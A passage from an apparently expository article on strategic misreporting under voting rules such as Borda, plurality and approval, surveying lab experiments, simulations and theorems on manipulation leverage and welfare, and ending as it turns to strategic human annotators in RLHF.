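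The increase probably reflects the risk of a misreport backfiring, which people who could see the ballots didn't face. After the burial, a leads by only one point, so c wins if voter 2 unexpectedly swaps a and c. A successful misreport would earn voter 1 an extra €1.50, but a win for c or d would cost them at least €1.80.

Participants who did not manipulate this way did not usually vote sincerely either, though. Among those who knew the others' preferences but not their ballots, 47% misreported in the opposite direction, by moving b, their second choice, to the top. With this ballot, shown in the third row of the table, b wins by three points instead of one. Participants said they wanted to avoid c or d. Since b would have won anyway, a count of insincere ballots would greatly overstate the harm.

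Even successful burials did not reduce the group's total payoff, because Kube and Puppe had made a and b worth the same in total to keep efficiency concerns out of the decision. The manipulator gained what the other two lost. Kube and Puppe also varied whether a or b paid everyone equally, but this did not significantly affect how often people manipulated.

Some false ballots were not strategic. About a quarter of the voters who knew only their own preferences also misreported them, and the rate was about the same in a follow-up where nobody had extra information. Several of these participants seem to have felt that they should do more than report their preferences.

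Kube and Puppe regard the rate of about 50% as an upper bound for real settings, which are usually more complicated. Real rates may be higher, however, because each participant played the informed role only once and learned no results until the end, so nobody could improve with practice.

If people use only some of their chances to manipulate, the condition for a change of rule becomes harder to meet. Suppose raters take a share $q$ of their profitable opportunities, the same under every rule. With $W$ and $L$ as before, rule $g$ overtakes rule $f$ when

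$$q\,\big[L(f)-L(g)\big] > W(f)-W(g).$$

In the earlier panel of five raters, Borda led plurality by 4 points when everyone reported sincerely, and rater 1's misreport lowered Borda's performance by 8 points. Plurality is therefore better only if a rater in that position misreports more than half the time. Borda's lead would be about 3 points at the misreporting rates found among people who couldn't see the ballots, and almost zero at the rates found among people who could.

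### Which rules need the most information

The share $q$ may depend on the rule, because manipulating some rules requires more knowledge. A cautious rater misreports only when they know enough of the other votes to be sure that doing so carries no risk. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) examines how many votes that takes under rules that use only each voter's first choice. If such a rule treats voters equally, respects unanimous votes and never drops a winner who gains a vote, then there is some situation in which a voter can misreport without risk while knowing at most half the panel's votes, rounded up.

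Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking meets these conditions. Suppose there are nine raters, and one of them prefers C to B and B to A. This rater has seen five other votes, four for B and one for A. Even with this rater's vote, C can get at most four votes and would lose a tie with B, so C can't win. A vote for B guarantees that B wins. If the rater votes for C instead, the three remaining raters could all choose A, which would tie with B and win alphabetically. Voting for B is therefore never worse for this rater than voting for C, and is sometimes better.

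Yoshimura also shows that counting opportunities for manipulation can mislead. One rule keeps the status quo unless everyone votes for the same alternative. When there are more voters than options, it has as few manipulable profiles as any rule that treats voters equally, uses only first choices and lets every option win. Yet a voter may need to see just one other vote to find a risk-free misreport. If that vote is for a compromise, the voter's own favourite can no longer win unanimously, so voting for the compromise can't leave the voter worse off. These results don't cover Borda, which uses the whole ranking.

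A manipulator willing to accept some risk can manage with less information about the other voters. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to act as a single strategic voter under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's own utilities and one summary of the other voters' preferences, such as the number of first places for each candidate or the majority winner of each pair.

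Borda was highly manipulable even when the manipulator knew only who won each head-to-head contest, and knowing the margins helped further. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, was much more resistant. A fully informed voter could manipulate it quite profitably, but the networks, with their limited information, captured far less of that potential gain. With six candidates, first-place totals were useful for manipulating plurality but almost useless for the other rules.

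A lack of information therefore protects some rules much more than others, and it does not protect Borda well. However, Holliday and colleagues measured how much the manipulator gains and left the other voters' losses for future work. Only two of their eight rules, Borda and plurality, are scoring rules.

### Three rules with human voters

In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, Granic (2016) measured group welfare when 336 participants voted in groups of seven under Borda, plurality or approval voting, in which voters may approve as many options as they like. Three voters in each group favoured B. The other four ranked B last and were split between A and C as their first choice. Everyone's second choice was D, which had the highest total payoff.

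Some groups knew everybody's preferences. In the others, members knew only their own preferences and the results of past elections. The table gives the average total payoff on a scale where 0 is the worst option for the group and 1 is the best:

| Rule | If everyone is sincere | Preferences known | Preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Approval | 0.17 if voters approve one option, 1 if they approve two | 0.84 | 0.73 |
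| Plurality | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Borda lost about 0.17 compared with sincere voting, whether or not people knew each other's preferences. Plurality gained from insincere voting, because sincere votes elect B and the majority can only prevent this by abandoning its favourites. Doing so was much easier when people knew each other's preferences. D won 54% of plurality elections with that knowledge and 9% without it, but more than 70% of Borda elections in both cases.

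Insincere voting reduced Borda's lead over plurality from 0.83 to 0.47 when voters didn't know the others' preferences and to 0.21 when they did, but Borda stayed ahead. By the last election, its lead in the informed groups had fallen to 0.13. Approval matched Borda in the informed groups and trailed it in the others.

Granic used only one pattern of preferences, in which everyone ranked a compromise second. This pattern favours rules that count second places. The groups also stayed together for eight elections at a time, so even the uninformed voters could learn from earlier results. People who vote together only once would have less information.

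## How many honest votes one false ballot is worth

A rater who dislikes the likely result can lie about their ranking or bring in people who honestly share it. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares these options by counting how many honest copies of the rater's ballot guarantee a result the rater likes at least as much as the result of their best lie. This number is the rule's manipulation leverage. Borda has the lowest leverage of any scoring rule unless the options are numerous compared with the voters, despite its long-standing reputation for being easy to manipulate.

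### Honest copies against a lie

The profile $P + kP_i$ contains the rankings of all raters, $P$, plus $k$ extra copies of rater $i$'s true ranking. The leverage of rule $f$ with $n$ raters is the smallest $K$ such that, for every $k \ge K$, rater $i$ likes $f(P + kP_i)$ at least as much as the result of misreporting, $f(P'_i, P_{-i})$. This must hold for every set of rankings $P$, every rater $i$ and every misreport $P'_i$. A strategyproof rule has a leverage of zero. The definition takes the worst case over all possible panels, so it needs no preference culture or utilities.

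Berker and colleagues illustrate it with four options. With 13 voters, their example looks like this:

- Voter 1: A B C D
- Voter 2: D A B C
- Three voters: B C D A
- Three voters: C D A B
- Five voters: D C B A

Under Borda, D beats C by one point. Voter 1 likes D least and can elect C by reporting C A B D. The table compares this lie with honest copies of voter 1's ballot:

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Borda winner |
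|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 8 | 17 | 26 | 27 | D |
| Voter 1 reports C A B D | 7 | 16 | 28 | 27 | C |
| One honest copy added | 11 | 19 | 27 | 27 | tie of C and D |
| Two honest copies added | 14 | 21 | 28 | 27 | C |

Two honest copies are enough to elect C whatever the tie-break, so the lie is worth two honest votes.

Under instant runoff, D also wins if everyone votes honestly, and the same lie again elects C. The lie keeps C in the race longer than B, and C then gains B's three supporters and beats D by seven votes to six. Honest copies of voter 1's ballot don't help C, because they count for A while A is in the race and for B after that. If ties are broken in D's favor, D keeps winning until there are 12 copies, which give A an outright majority.

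Extra copies of a ballot can even produce a worse result for its voter. In another of their examples, with 27 voters and five options under instant runoff, adding two to six copies of one voter's ballot elects that voter's second choice, adding eight to eighteen elects the last choice, and adding twenty or more elects the first. This is why the definition requires the guarantee to hold for every larger number of copies.

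### Why Borda's figure does not grow with the electorate

With $m$ options, Borda's leverage is $m-2$, however many people vote. To see why, suppose a rater truly prefers X to W and changes the winner from W to X by lying.

1. The honest ballot already gives X at least one point more than W, and no ballot can give X more than $m-1$ points more. The lie therefore moves the gap by at most $m-2$ points, so W was at most $m-2$ points ahead.
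2. Each honest copy gives X at least one more point than W. After $m-2$ copies, X has caught up.
3. X also catches up with every other option that the rater likes less than X. None of them started further ahead than W, and each loses at least one point to X with every copy.
4. The winner is then X or something the rater likes even better. X can end up tied with a worse option only if the same two options were tied after the lie, and the tie-break then favours X both times.

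The number of voters never enters this argument.

Under plurality, the second step fails because an honest ballot gives a point only to the rater's first choice, so it can't help a second choice beat a third. Suppose one rater ranks A first, B second and C third, six others put B first, and six put C first. Ties go to C, then B, then A. C wins if everyone votes honestly, but if the first rater votes for B, B wins seven to six. Adding honest copies of the first rater's ballot can change the result only by electing A, which takes six copies. In general, plurality's leverage is $(n-1)/2$, rounded up, so one false ballot can be worth up to $n/2$ honest ones.

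### Leverage across the scoring rules

To compare scoring rules, scale the points so that first place earns 1 and last place earns 0. Let $d$ be the gap between two neighbouring places on a rater's true ranking. If the rater wants the upper of these two options to beat the lower one, a false ballot can shift the contest by up to $1-d$, while an honest copy shifts it by $d$. Matching the lie in that contest therefore takes up to

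$$\frac{1-d}{d} = \frac{1}{d} - 1$$

copies. The $m-1$ gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/(m-1)$. Borda is the only rule with no gap smaller than that.

Every other scoring rule therefore has a place in the ranking where a lie can outweigh more than $m-2$ honest copies. Fewer copies may still satisfy the rater by electing an option that the rater likes even better, but in the worst case this takes at least as many copies as under plurality. Berker and colleagues conclude that Borda has the lowest leverage of any scoring rule if $m-2$ is less than $(n-1)/2$, and that plurality does otherwise. They prove this for panel sizes divisible by four.

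For 100 raters and five options, their formulas give these values:

| Rule | Leverage |
|---|---|
| Borda | 3 |
| Geometric, p = 2 | 14 |
| Geometric, p = 1/2 | 14 |
| Plurality | 50 |
| 2-approval, 3-approval, 4-approval | no finite limit |

With ten raters and 50 options, Borda and plurality switch order, because Borda's leverage is 48 and plurality's is 5. Berker and colleagues mention that options may far outnumber voters in AI evaluation, for example when a few benchmarks or evaluators compare many models or outputs.

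Leverage is unbounded under any scoring rule that gives the same points for first and second place, as the approval rules do. Suppose all raters rank A first and B second, and B wins ties. Under 2-approval, A and B tie, so B wins, and adding any number of copies of the same honest ballot doesn't change this. A single rater can elect A by approving another option instead of B.

### A floor for all rules

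Berker and colleagues prove that $m-2$ is the lowest limit that can hold for every panel size under any rule, whether or not it is a scoring rule, that treats all raters alike and lets every option win for some set of ballots. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the general construction behind the proof over repeated exchanges with the researchers, who then rewrote much of it.

Rules that don't meet the conditions can have leverage below $m-2$. Plurality does on small panels, but its leverage has no limit that holds for all panel sizes. A rule that applies Borda to three fixed options and ignores the rest has a leverage of only 1, but the other options can never win.

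The result extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Even if a rater gets extra votes for being honest, there is some bonus of at least $m-3$ votes at which the rater can still gain by lying.

Rules that follow majorities have high leverage on large panels. Copeland, for example, uses only the winner of each head-to-head contest, so one false vote that tips a close contest has the same effect as a landslide. Its leverage is at least $n-2$. This matters when developers decide whether to record majority verdicts, which lead to Copeland, or vote splits, which ideally lead to Borda. If 100 annotators rank five outputs to choose one winner, one false ballot can be worth 98 honest ballots or more under Copeland, but never more than three under Borda.

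The limit doesn't depend on the number of voters, which also helps when all raters face the same choice. Suppose each rater can either report honestly and have the ballot count $m-1$ times, or lie and have it count once. Under Borda, honesty is then never worse than lying, whatever the other raters do.

Under a majority-following rule, no bonus of extra votes for honest ballots is large enough to keep every rater honest, even with three raters. Suppose they rank A B C, B C A and C A B, and C wins when all three are honest. The first rater can give up the bonus and copy the second rater's ballot. The ranking B C A then has one more vote than C A B, so B wins, which the first rater prefers to C. If A or B wins when all three are honest, one of the other raters can do the same. In practice, a developer could not give this bonus, since nobody can see which ballots are honest.

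### Leverage and welfare loss

Leverage compares two things that one rater could do and doesn't measure the effect on other raters. In both of the worst cases for leverage, the lie benefits a majority of raters. In the 2-approval example, it elects everyone's first choice instead of everyone's second choice, which raises Borda welfare from 75 to 100 when there are five options. In the 13-rater plurality example, it elects B, which seven raters prefer to C.

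A rule can have unbounded leverage without making a false ballot unusually powerful. On the scale from 0 to 1, with ten options, a false ballot can shift a contest by up to 8/9 under Borda and only slightly more, up to 1, under 5-approval. The rules differ more in the effect of each honest copy, which shifts the contest by at least 1/9 under Borda but may not shift it at all under 5-approval.

Welfare loss measures the false ballot's average effect on the group, not how many honest copies the ballot is worth. So (m/2)-approval can have unbounded leverage and still keep the most welfare in simulations with spatial preferences, where a false ballot mostly replaces one widely approved option with another.

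The two geometric rules in the table show that leverage is a poor guide to welfare loss. Both have a leverage of 14 because the smallest gap in each is one fifteenth of the range. That gap lies between the last two places for p = 2 and between the first two for p = 1/2. But when Ianovski and colleagues simulated a misreporting rater, convex rules such as p = 2 lost very little welfare, while concave rules such as p = 1/2 lost the most.

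Borda's poor reputation comes largely from research on how often voters can manipulate it. Durand (2026) adds to this in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, using a model in which each voter holds one common ranking with probability $\theta$ and a random ranking otherwise. In a large electorate, some coalition can almost certainly manipulate the result if $\theta$ is below a threshold, and almost certainly none can if it is above. The thresholds are

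$$\theta_{\text{plurality}} = \frac{m-2}{3m-2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{Borda}} = \frac{m-2}{m+1}.$$

With five options, these are 23% and 50%, so Borda can be manipulated in a much wider range of electorates. Instant runoff is particularly resistant to manipulation in this model, although its leverage of $n-1$ is as high as that of any rule that always elects a majority's first choice. Durand also tested the model on Netflix ratings and real elections, and it correctly ranked most rules by how often coalitions could manipulate them.

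The disagreement arises partly because Durand allows coalitions of any size, while leverage concerns a single rater. Just below Borda's threshold, about a quarter of the voters would prefer the runner-up and could join a coalition. Berker and colleagues see no clear correlation between leverage and other measures of manipulability.

Low leverage therefore doesn't show that Borda loses little welfare, and it can't replace $L(f)$ in the condition for changing the rule. Leverage could still affect that condition through $q$, the share of profitable misreports that raters make. If raters can easily find allies, they have less reason to work out a lie under Borda than under plurality, at least on large panels. This is a guess about behaviour, which the theorems do not test.

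### Full rankings and safe lies

Leverage applies to rules that pick a single winner, but a reward model ranks all the outputs. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) measures manipulation when the result is a full ranking. A rater's utility is the number of pairs the result puts in the same order as the rater's true ranking. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply this utility. For every scoring rule with three or more options, the ratio is infinite, because a rater who disagrees with the result on every pair has zero utility and can sometimes gain by lying.

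A small Borda panel shows how much such a rater can gain. Two raters rank ten options in exactly opposite orders, so all the options tie, and the tie-break follows the second rater's ranking. The first rater agrees with the result on none of the 45 pairs. If this rater moves their first choice down to sixth place, the next five options gain a point each and finish above the remaining four. The first choice finishes last, but the rater now agrees with the result on 20 pairs.

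The ratio would also be infinite if the lie had gained only one pair, so it can't distinguish between scoring rules. The absolute gains are more informative. Lederer shows that a lie can gain about $m^2/4$ pairs under any rule that gives fewer points for each lower place, such as Borda, but at most $m-2$ under plurality.

Some rules outside the scoring family have a finite ratio. The lowest Lederer found is $m-2$, for a rule that orders options by the worst place any rater gives them. But under that rule, one rater can send any option to the bottom, or into a tie for the bottom, by ranking it last. Concave scoring rules give raters a similar veto.

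In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) count how many other raters' ballots a cautious rater must know before a safe lie exists. Yoshimura does the same for rules that use only first choices. For scoring rules with $n$ raters and $m$ options, the number is between roughly $n/m$ and $n/2$. It is highest for plurality and lowest for $(m-1)$-approval, also called anti-plurality. With 100 raters and five options, a rater needs to know about 51 ballots under plurality and about 20 under 4-approval.

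The reason is that a safe lie usually requires knowing that some option can't win. Under 4-approval, each rater in effect votes against one of the five options. With 100 negative votes, at least one option receives 20 or fewer, so an option with 21 is certain to lose. A rater who knows that their least favourite is in this position can safely cast their negative vote against a stronger rival. Under plurality, as in the earlier nine-rater example, the rater must instead be sure that their own favourite can't win, which takes about half the ballots. Hartman and colleagues give no exact figure for Borda, and their general bounds allow any value in the range.

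## When strategic reporting raises welfare

Plurality's small gain from one manipulator was a negative welfare loss, meaning that welfare rose. Lehtinen (2007) argues in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* that such gains are normal under Borda when everyone is willing to vote strategically and welfare reflects how strongly people feel. The simulations support this for three options. With more options, most of the case for Borda disappears, while the case for approval voting remains much stronger.

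### Simulated voters with noisy information

Each simulated Borda election has 201 voters and three options. It runs like this:

1. Each voter gets a random utility for every option, so that all six rankings are equally likely.
2. Each voter sees a noisy version of the options' sincere Borda scores and estimates which option will finish ahead of which.
3. The voter considers two misreports, burying the second choice or lifting it to the top.
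4. The voter misreports if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost by more than a threshold.

Let $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ be a voter's utilities for their first, second and third choices, and $p_{jk}$ their estimate of the probability that choice $j$ outscores choice $k$. The expected gain from burying the second choice is

$$\big(1-2\,|p_{12}-\tfrac12|\big)(U_1-U_2),$$

which is largest when the voter expects a close race between their top two. The expected cost comes from the risk of electing the last choice:

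$$(1-p_{13})(1-p_{23})\big[p_{12}(U_1-U_3)+(1-p_{12})(U_2-U_3)\big].$$

Suppose a voter has $U_1 = 0.9$, $U_3 = 0.1$, $p_{12} = p_{23} = 0.7$ and $p_{13} = 0.8$. If the second choice is worth 0.3, the gain from burying it is 0.36 and the loss is about 0.04. If it is worth 0.5, the gain falls to 0.24 and the loss stays about the same. With a threshold of 0.25, the voter buries the second choice in the first case and votes honestly in the second.

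About 60% of voters misreport when the threshold is zero, 10–12% when it is 0.25, and under 2% when it is 0.5. Lehtinen considers 0.25 the most realistic, based on estimates from real elections.

Welfare here means utilitarian efficiency, the share of elections won by the option with the highest total utility. In some runs with options X, Y and Z, the intensity of voters' preferences is correlated with their rankings. Voters who rank X second tend to like it nearly as much as their favourite, while voters who rank Y second tend to dislike it nearly as much as their last choice. The rankings remain equally common, so no ranking-based rule can account for this difference when voters are sincere.

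In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) ran similar simulations with 2,001 voters. Under approval voting, voters can approve any number of options, and a sincere voter approves every option they value above their average for the three.

Lehtinen plots efficiency as curves, but the set-up implies approximate figures for sincere voting in a very large electorate. In the middle column, X is worth three quarters of the way from worst to best, on average, to voters who rank it second, and Y is worth one quarter:

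| Rule | Sincere, no correlation | Sincere, strong correlation | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | about 67% | 33% | well above sincere |
| Borda | about 75% | 33% | above sincere, with one exception |
| Approval | about 76% | 100% | often close to 100% |

The exception for Borda occurs when the threshold is zero and the correlation is weak or absent. Most voters then misreport, even for tiny expected gains, and efficiency falls. Noisier signals made strategic voting only slightly less beneficial.

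Lehtinen concludes that approval is more efficient than any other rule tested with these methods, including Borda. But the approval electorate was ten times the size of the Borda electorate. When Lehtinen cut it to 21 voters, efficiency fell throughout, although the benefit of strategic voting became clearer. Part of approval's advantage over Borda may therefore come from the larger electorate.

### How misreports carry intensity

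A Borda ballot gives the second choice one point whether the voter loves it or barely tolerates it. Strategic voting partly corrects this, because how much voters value their second choice affects which way they misreport.

Suppose 100 voters hold each of the six rankings, so sincere voting gives every option 600 points. On a scale from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first, second-choice values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for X, between 0 and 0.5 for Y, and between 0 and 1 for Z. To keep the example simple, ignore beliefs about who is winning. Voters lift a second choice worth more than 0.6 and bury one worth less than 0.4. Each misreport moves one point:

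| True ranking | Misreports | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Y Z | 80 bury Y | 0 | −80 | +80 |
| Z Y X | 80 bury Y | +80 | −80 | 0 |
| Z X Y | 80 lift X | +80 | 0 | −80 |
| Y X Z | 80 lift X | +80 | −80 | 0 |
| Y Z X | 40 lift Z, 40 bury Z | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| X Z Y | 40 lift Z, 40 bury Z | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| **New total** | | **840** | **360** | **600** |

X now wins clearly, and it does have the highest total utility. The misreports reveal something that the honest rankings left out.

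Approval voters can express intensity without misreporting, by choosing whether to approve their second choice. In one of Lehtinen's strongly correlated runs, about 87% of strategic voters who ranked X second approved it, compared with 50% of those who ranked Z second and 12% of those who ranked Y second. Including first choices, X was approved by about 62% of the electorate, Z by 50% and Y by 37%.

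Better information can weaken this effect. When voters also learned how much support each option had, the efficiency of approval voting fell. Supporters of Y realised that Y had no chance, so nearly all of them approved their second choice, whether they liked it a lot or only slightly. Their votes then depended more on the options' chances of winning than on how strongly they preferred them.

Plurality had a similar problem even without this information. Voters who thought their favourite had no chance would switch to a second choice they barely preferred to the last, which Lehtinen considers unrealistic. Efficiency under plurality became very high once voters knew about intensities and switched only if they valued their second choice at least a fifth of the way up the scale from their worst candidate to their best. With the same restriction but no information about intensities, plurality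 stayed clearly behind approval.

The effect also depends on the type of misreport. Strategic voting raised efficiency at every level of correlation when Borda voters could only lift their second choice, but if they could only bury it, efficiency rose only when the correlation was strong. The result for burial, the misreport that most worries critics of Borda, is therefore weaker than Lehtinen's conclusion suggests.

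These gains also depend on a cardinal measure of welfare. Sincere Borda voting maximises Borda welfare by definition, so misreporting can never raise it. In Lehtinen's simulations, strategic Borda voting also elected the majority winner less often. The majority winner is an option that beats every other head to head. Anyone who judges outcomes by rankings alone would therefore conclude that strategic voting did harm.

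Lehtinen replies that if intensities influence how people vote, they should count when we judge the result. This requires comparing utilities between people, but the benefits persisted when Lehtinen gave some groups of voters wider utility scales than others. Lehtinen accepts that the scales must have limits. If one of three voters values X at 2 and the others value it at 0, while all three value Y at 0.5, X has the higher total, but many people would still choose Y.

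### Strategy on one side and on both

Misreports by opposing groups can cancel out. Take the earlier burial example under Borda, with three raters for A, two for B, and C third on every sincere ballot. Here is what happens as more raters bury their rival:

| Who buries the rival | A | B | C | Winner | Borda welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 17 | 10 | A | 90 |
| One B supporter | 15 | 17 | 11 | B | 85 |
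| One supporter on each side | 15 | 14 | 12 | A | 90 |
| All five | 12 | 8 | 15 | C | 50 |

If one rater on each side buries the other side's favorite, the two burials offset each other and the result is the same as under sincere reporting. But if all five raters do this, C wins, even though they all prefer both A and B to C.

*Strategic Voting in Open Primaries* (Chen and Yang, 2002) studies primaries that let people outside a party help choose its candidate, which are meant to attract moderate votes. If outsiders vote strategically, the result can be more extreme than if only members vote. Members who expect this may vote strategically in response, which can coordinate the votes of the party's supporters. The overall effect depends partly on the party's size and how many outsiders turn out. *Crashing the Party* (Cherry and Kroll, 2003) found little strategic voting overall in laboratory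 primaries, though more open formats produced more of it.

Lehtinen also tested what happens when only some voters can be strategic, by making voters with one of the six rankings always vote sincerely. Strategic voting under Borda still raised efficiency, but slightly less than before. One reason is that voters with the same ranking can misreport in opposite directions, depending on how much they like their second choice and what they expect to happen.

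This test leaves five of the six groups strategic, so it doesn't cover cases where only one voter or one bloc is strategic. In the 600-voter example, if only voters with the ranking X Z Y misreport, Y wins with 640 points, although it has the lowest total utility.

Why few people misreport therefore matters more than how many do. At Lehtinen's preferred threshold, about a tenth of voters misreport, and they are the voters with the most to gain and come from all sides. If a tenth misreport because only one group has the information or the motive, their ballots favor that group's interests and no opposing misreports offset them.

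### More than three options

*In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) found that Borda could elect almost the worst option when every voter responded strategically to the same published ranking of the options. In one set of simulations, 11 voters judged 15 options that had a true order of quality, and sometimes made mistakes. The winner's average true place was 1.10 under sincere Borda voting and 14.41 after one round of strategic responses.

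The strategic Borda voters put their preferred option among the top two first and the other last. They then fill the remaining places so as to hurt the leader's closest rivals, which usually means putting the weakest option second. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of voters prefers the second-placed option to the leader, and everyone agrees about the rest. With $m$ options, the average scores per voter are

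$$\text{leader: } (m-1)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{weakest option: } m-2.$$

The weakest option beats the leader once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/(m-1)$. With three options this would take more than half the voters, so the problem does not appear in studies limited to three options, as Laslier points out. With four options it takes just over a third of the voters, and with 15 options and 11 voters, one dissenter is enough.

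This outcome requires almost everyone to vote strategically at once. In the same simple model with 15 options and 10% dissenters, the leader wins if about 3% of voters stay sincere. Later rounds of Laslier's simulation, in which voters responded to the previous result, also gave less extreme results, with average places of 4.90, 1.54, 5.35 and 2.32. All four were still worse than sincere Borda voting.

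Approval voting did much better under similar conditions. Voters approved the options they preferred to the leader, and approved the leader if they preferred it to the runner-up. Laslier started from the Copeland ranking, whose winner had an average true place of 2.35. Over five rounds of strategic approval voting, the winner's average place improved to between 1.24 and 1.47.

The contrast was similar when voters and options were random points on a line. With 15 options, Borda elected the majority winner 62% of the time when voters were sincere and only 16% of the time after one strategic round, while approval elected it every time.

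### What equilibrium guarantees

In an equilibrium, voters have adjusted to each other's strategies. Demeze and colleagues, whose equilibria must withstand joint changes by any group of voters, extend their three-option results to $m$ options. With many voters, the following shares prefer the equilibrium winner to the sincere winner, if the two differ:

| Rule | Smallest share who gain | Largest share who gain |
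|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2 | 1 − 1/m |
| Borda | 1/2 | 1 − 1/m |
| Antiplurality, or (m−1)-approval | 1/m | everyone |

The guarantee of one half holds because, under plurality, any majority can elect an option by voting for it together. If most voters preferred the sincere winner to the new result, they could elect it, so the new result would not be an equilibrium. The upper limit for plurality holds because the sincere winner is the favourite of at least $1/m$ of the voters, who are all worse off when another option wins.

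Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that, with three options, a united majority has this power under every scoring rule that makes second place worth no more than half of first place. Antiplurality does not give a majority this power. If 40 voters put A last, the 60 who want A to win must divide their last places between B and C, so at least one of those options gets 30 or fewer last places and finishes ahead of A.

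Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes sincerely, plurality elects A. If B's supporters switch to C, C wins, but five voters prefer B to C and could elect B together. Only B's victory can be stable against such coordinated switches, and it raises Borda welfare from 43 to 64 out of 100.

Total utility may not rise even when a majority of voters gain. A majority is also guaranteed to gain only if other voters respond to the manipulation. If one person manipulates and nobody reacts, as few as one third of voters may gain under plurality or Borda, according to earlier work by two members of the same team.

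Voters who can't coordinate may also get stuck in a bad equilibrium, such as Bailey and Tovey's plurality example, in which the winner is nobody's favourite. With three options and a large electorate, Borda welfare in that example falls from about 83 to 33, so adding voters doesn't remove the risk.

Caution can prevent most of the harm from strategic voting. In *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, Emery and Wilson simulate voters who know almost nothing about each other and choose the ballot that limits how much they could regret their choice. Under plurality, these voters always elected the candidate who would have won if everyone had voted sincerely. Under Borda with four options, they did so in 90% of elections with five voters and 99% with 30. The average loss of Borda welfare was about 0.4 points with five voters and 0.02 with 30.

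Emery and Wilson suggest that widespread strategic voting benefits society only when voters are well informed about each other. Lehtinen's results suggest that voters can know less than this, since quite noisy signals were enough, but those signals still contained some information about the real state of the race.

### How people vote in experiments

The simulated benefits require voters to choose their misreports well, which seems hard under Borda. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval and Borda in the laboratory. Plurality produced the most sincere votes and the most best responses, meaning ballots that served the voter's interests best given how others voted. Borda produced the fewest of both. If people often depart from their true ranking without finding a good strategy, their ballots may contain more error than information about how strong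 their preferences are.

*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reports that strategic theory predicted individual votes very well in one-round and approval elections but poorly in two-round elections. People voted strategically when the calculation was manageable and otherwise used simple rules of thumb or voted sincerely.

None of the three rules Bassi compares reliably prevents bad outcomes. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Way Elections*, an option that would lose every head-to-head contest occasionally won under each rule, with or without polls.

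However, human voters seem to find compromises more easily under approval and Borda than under plurality. *Voting for Compromises*, which covers three experiments with 5,820 people in total, found that plurality often selected egoistic options, while approval and Borda favoured fair and efficient ones. This fits Granic's earlier experiment, in which strategic voting reduced Borda's lead over plurality but did not remove it.

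### Efficiency against resistance

Green-Armytage and colleagues show how much efficiency a designer gives up by choosing a rule that is harder to manipulate. They built 126,637 three-candidate elections from German survey respondents' ratings of politicians. Resistance is the share of elections in which no group could gain by misreporting, and efficiency is measured under sincere voting:

| Rule | Resistance | Efficiency |
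|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Antiplurality | 55.1% | 87.7% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Random dictator | 100% | 51.8% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the majority winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. Random dictator elects the first choice on one ballot drawn at random.

Among the scoring rules tested, making second place worth more raises efficiency and lowers resistance until the rule reaches Borda. Concave rules, which make second place worth more than Borda does, are both less efficient and less resistant than Borda, so with three options there is no reason to choose one on these two measures. The trade-off is much milder outside the scoring rules, where Condorcet-Hare is almost as efficient as Borda and far more resistant.

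Borda's efficiency is about 5 points higher than plurality's, and groups can manipulate Borda in about 38% of these elections. The lead would disappear if strategy replaced the best option with a worse one in about one in seven of the manipulable elections and plurality's efficiency stayed the same. If strategy instead helps, as in Lehtinen's simulations, resistance to it is not an advantage in itself. Green-Armytage and colleagues expect burial under Borda to reduce efficiency, but they did not simulate the outcomes of strategic voting.

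### The best rule for each kind of behaviour

The best rule depends on who misreports and how many options there are:

| Behaviour | Conditions | Best rule among those compared |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | three options, utilitarian welfare | approval and Borda nearly level; approval if intensities are correlated with rankings |
| Everyone strategic, with noisy information | three options, utilitarian welfare | approval, with plurality close if voters know about intensities |
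| Everyone responds to the same ranking | 15 options with a true order | approval, far ahead of Borda |
| Everyone limits possible regret | four options | the same as under sincere voting, in nearly all elections |
| One strategic rater in ten | many options, welfare based on rankings | depends on the preference culture; often (m/2)-approval or a truncated Borda rule |

Approval's success doesn't carry over directly to the k-approval rules, which fix the number of approvals, so voters can't use that number to express intensity. The evidence on whether Borda or plurality works better with strategic voters is mixed. According to Lehtinen, strategic voting helps more under plurality than under Borda, but Borda produced better final outcomes in the experiments with people.

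Annotators might show how strong their preferences are by exaggerating their comparisons, but this would help the group only if people on all sides exaggerated and those with the strongest preferences exaggerated most.

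## What one misreporting annotator can do to a trained model, and what protection costs

When only one annotator exaggerates, a training method that adds up the strength of everyone's preferences can lose almost all of the group's welfare. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and also that every strategyproof training method can lose most of that welfare in the worst case. The results are milder in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, where Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under some conditions, and that one protected rule loses 16% to 42% of the achievable welfare on four sets of real choices.

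### Adding up reported rewards

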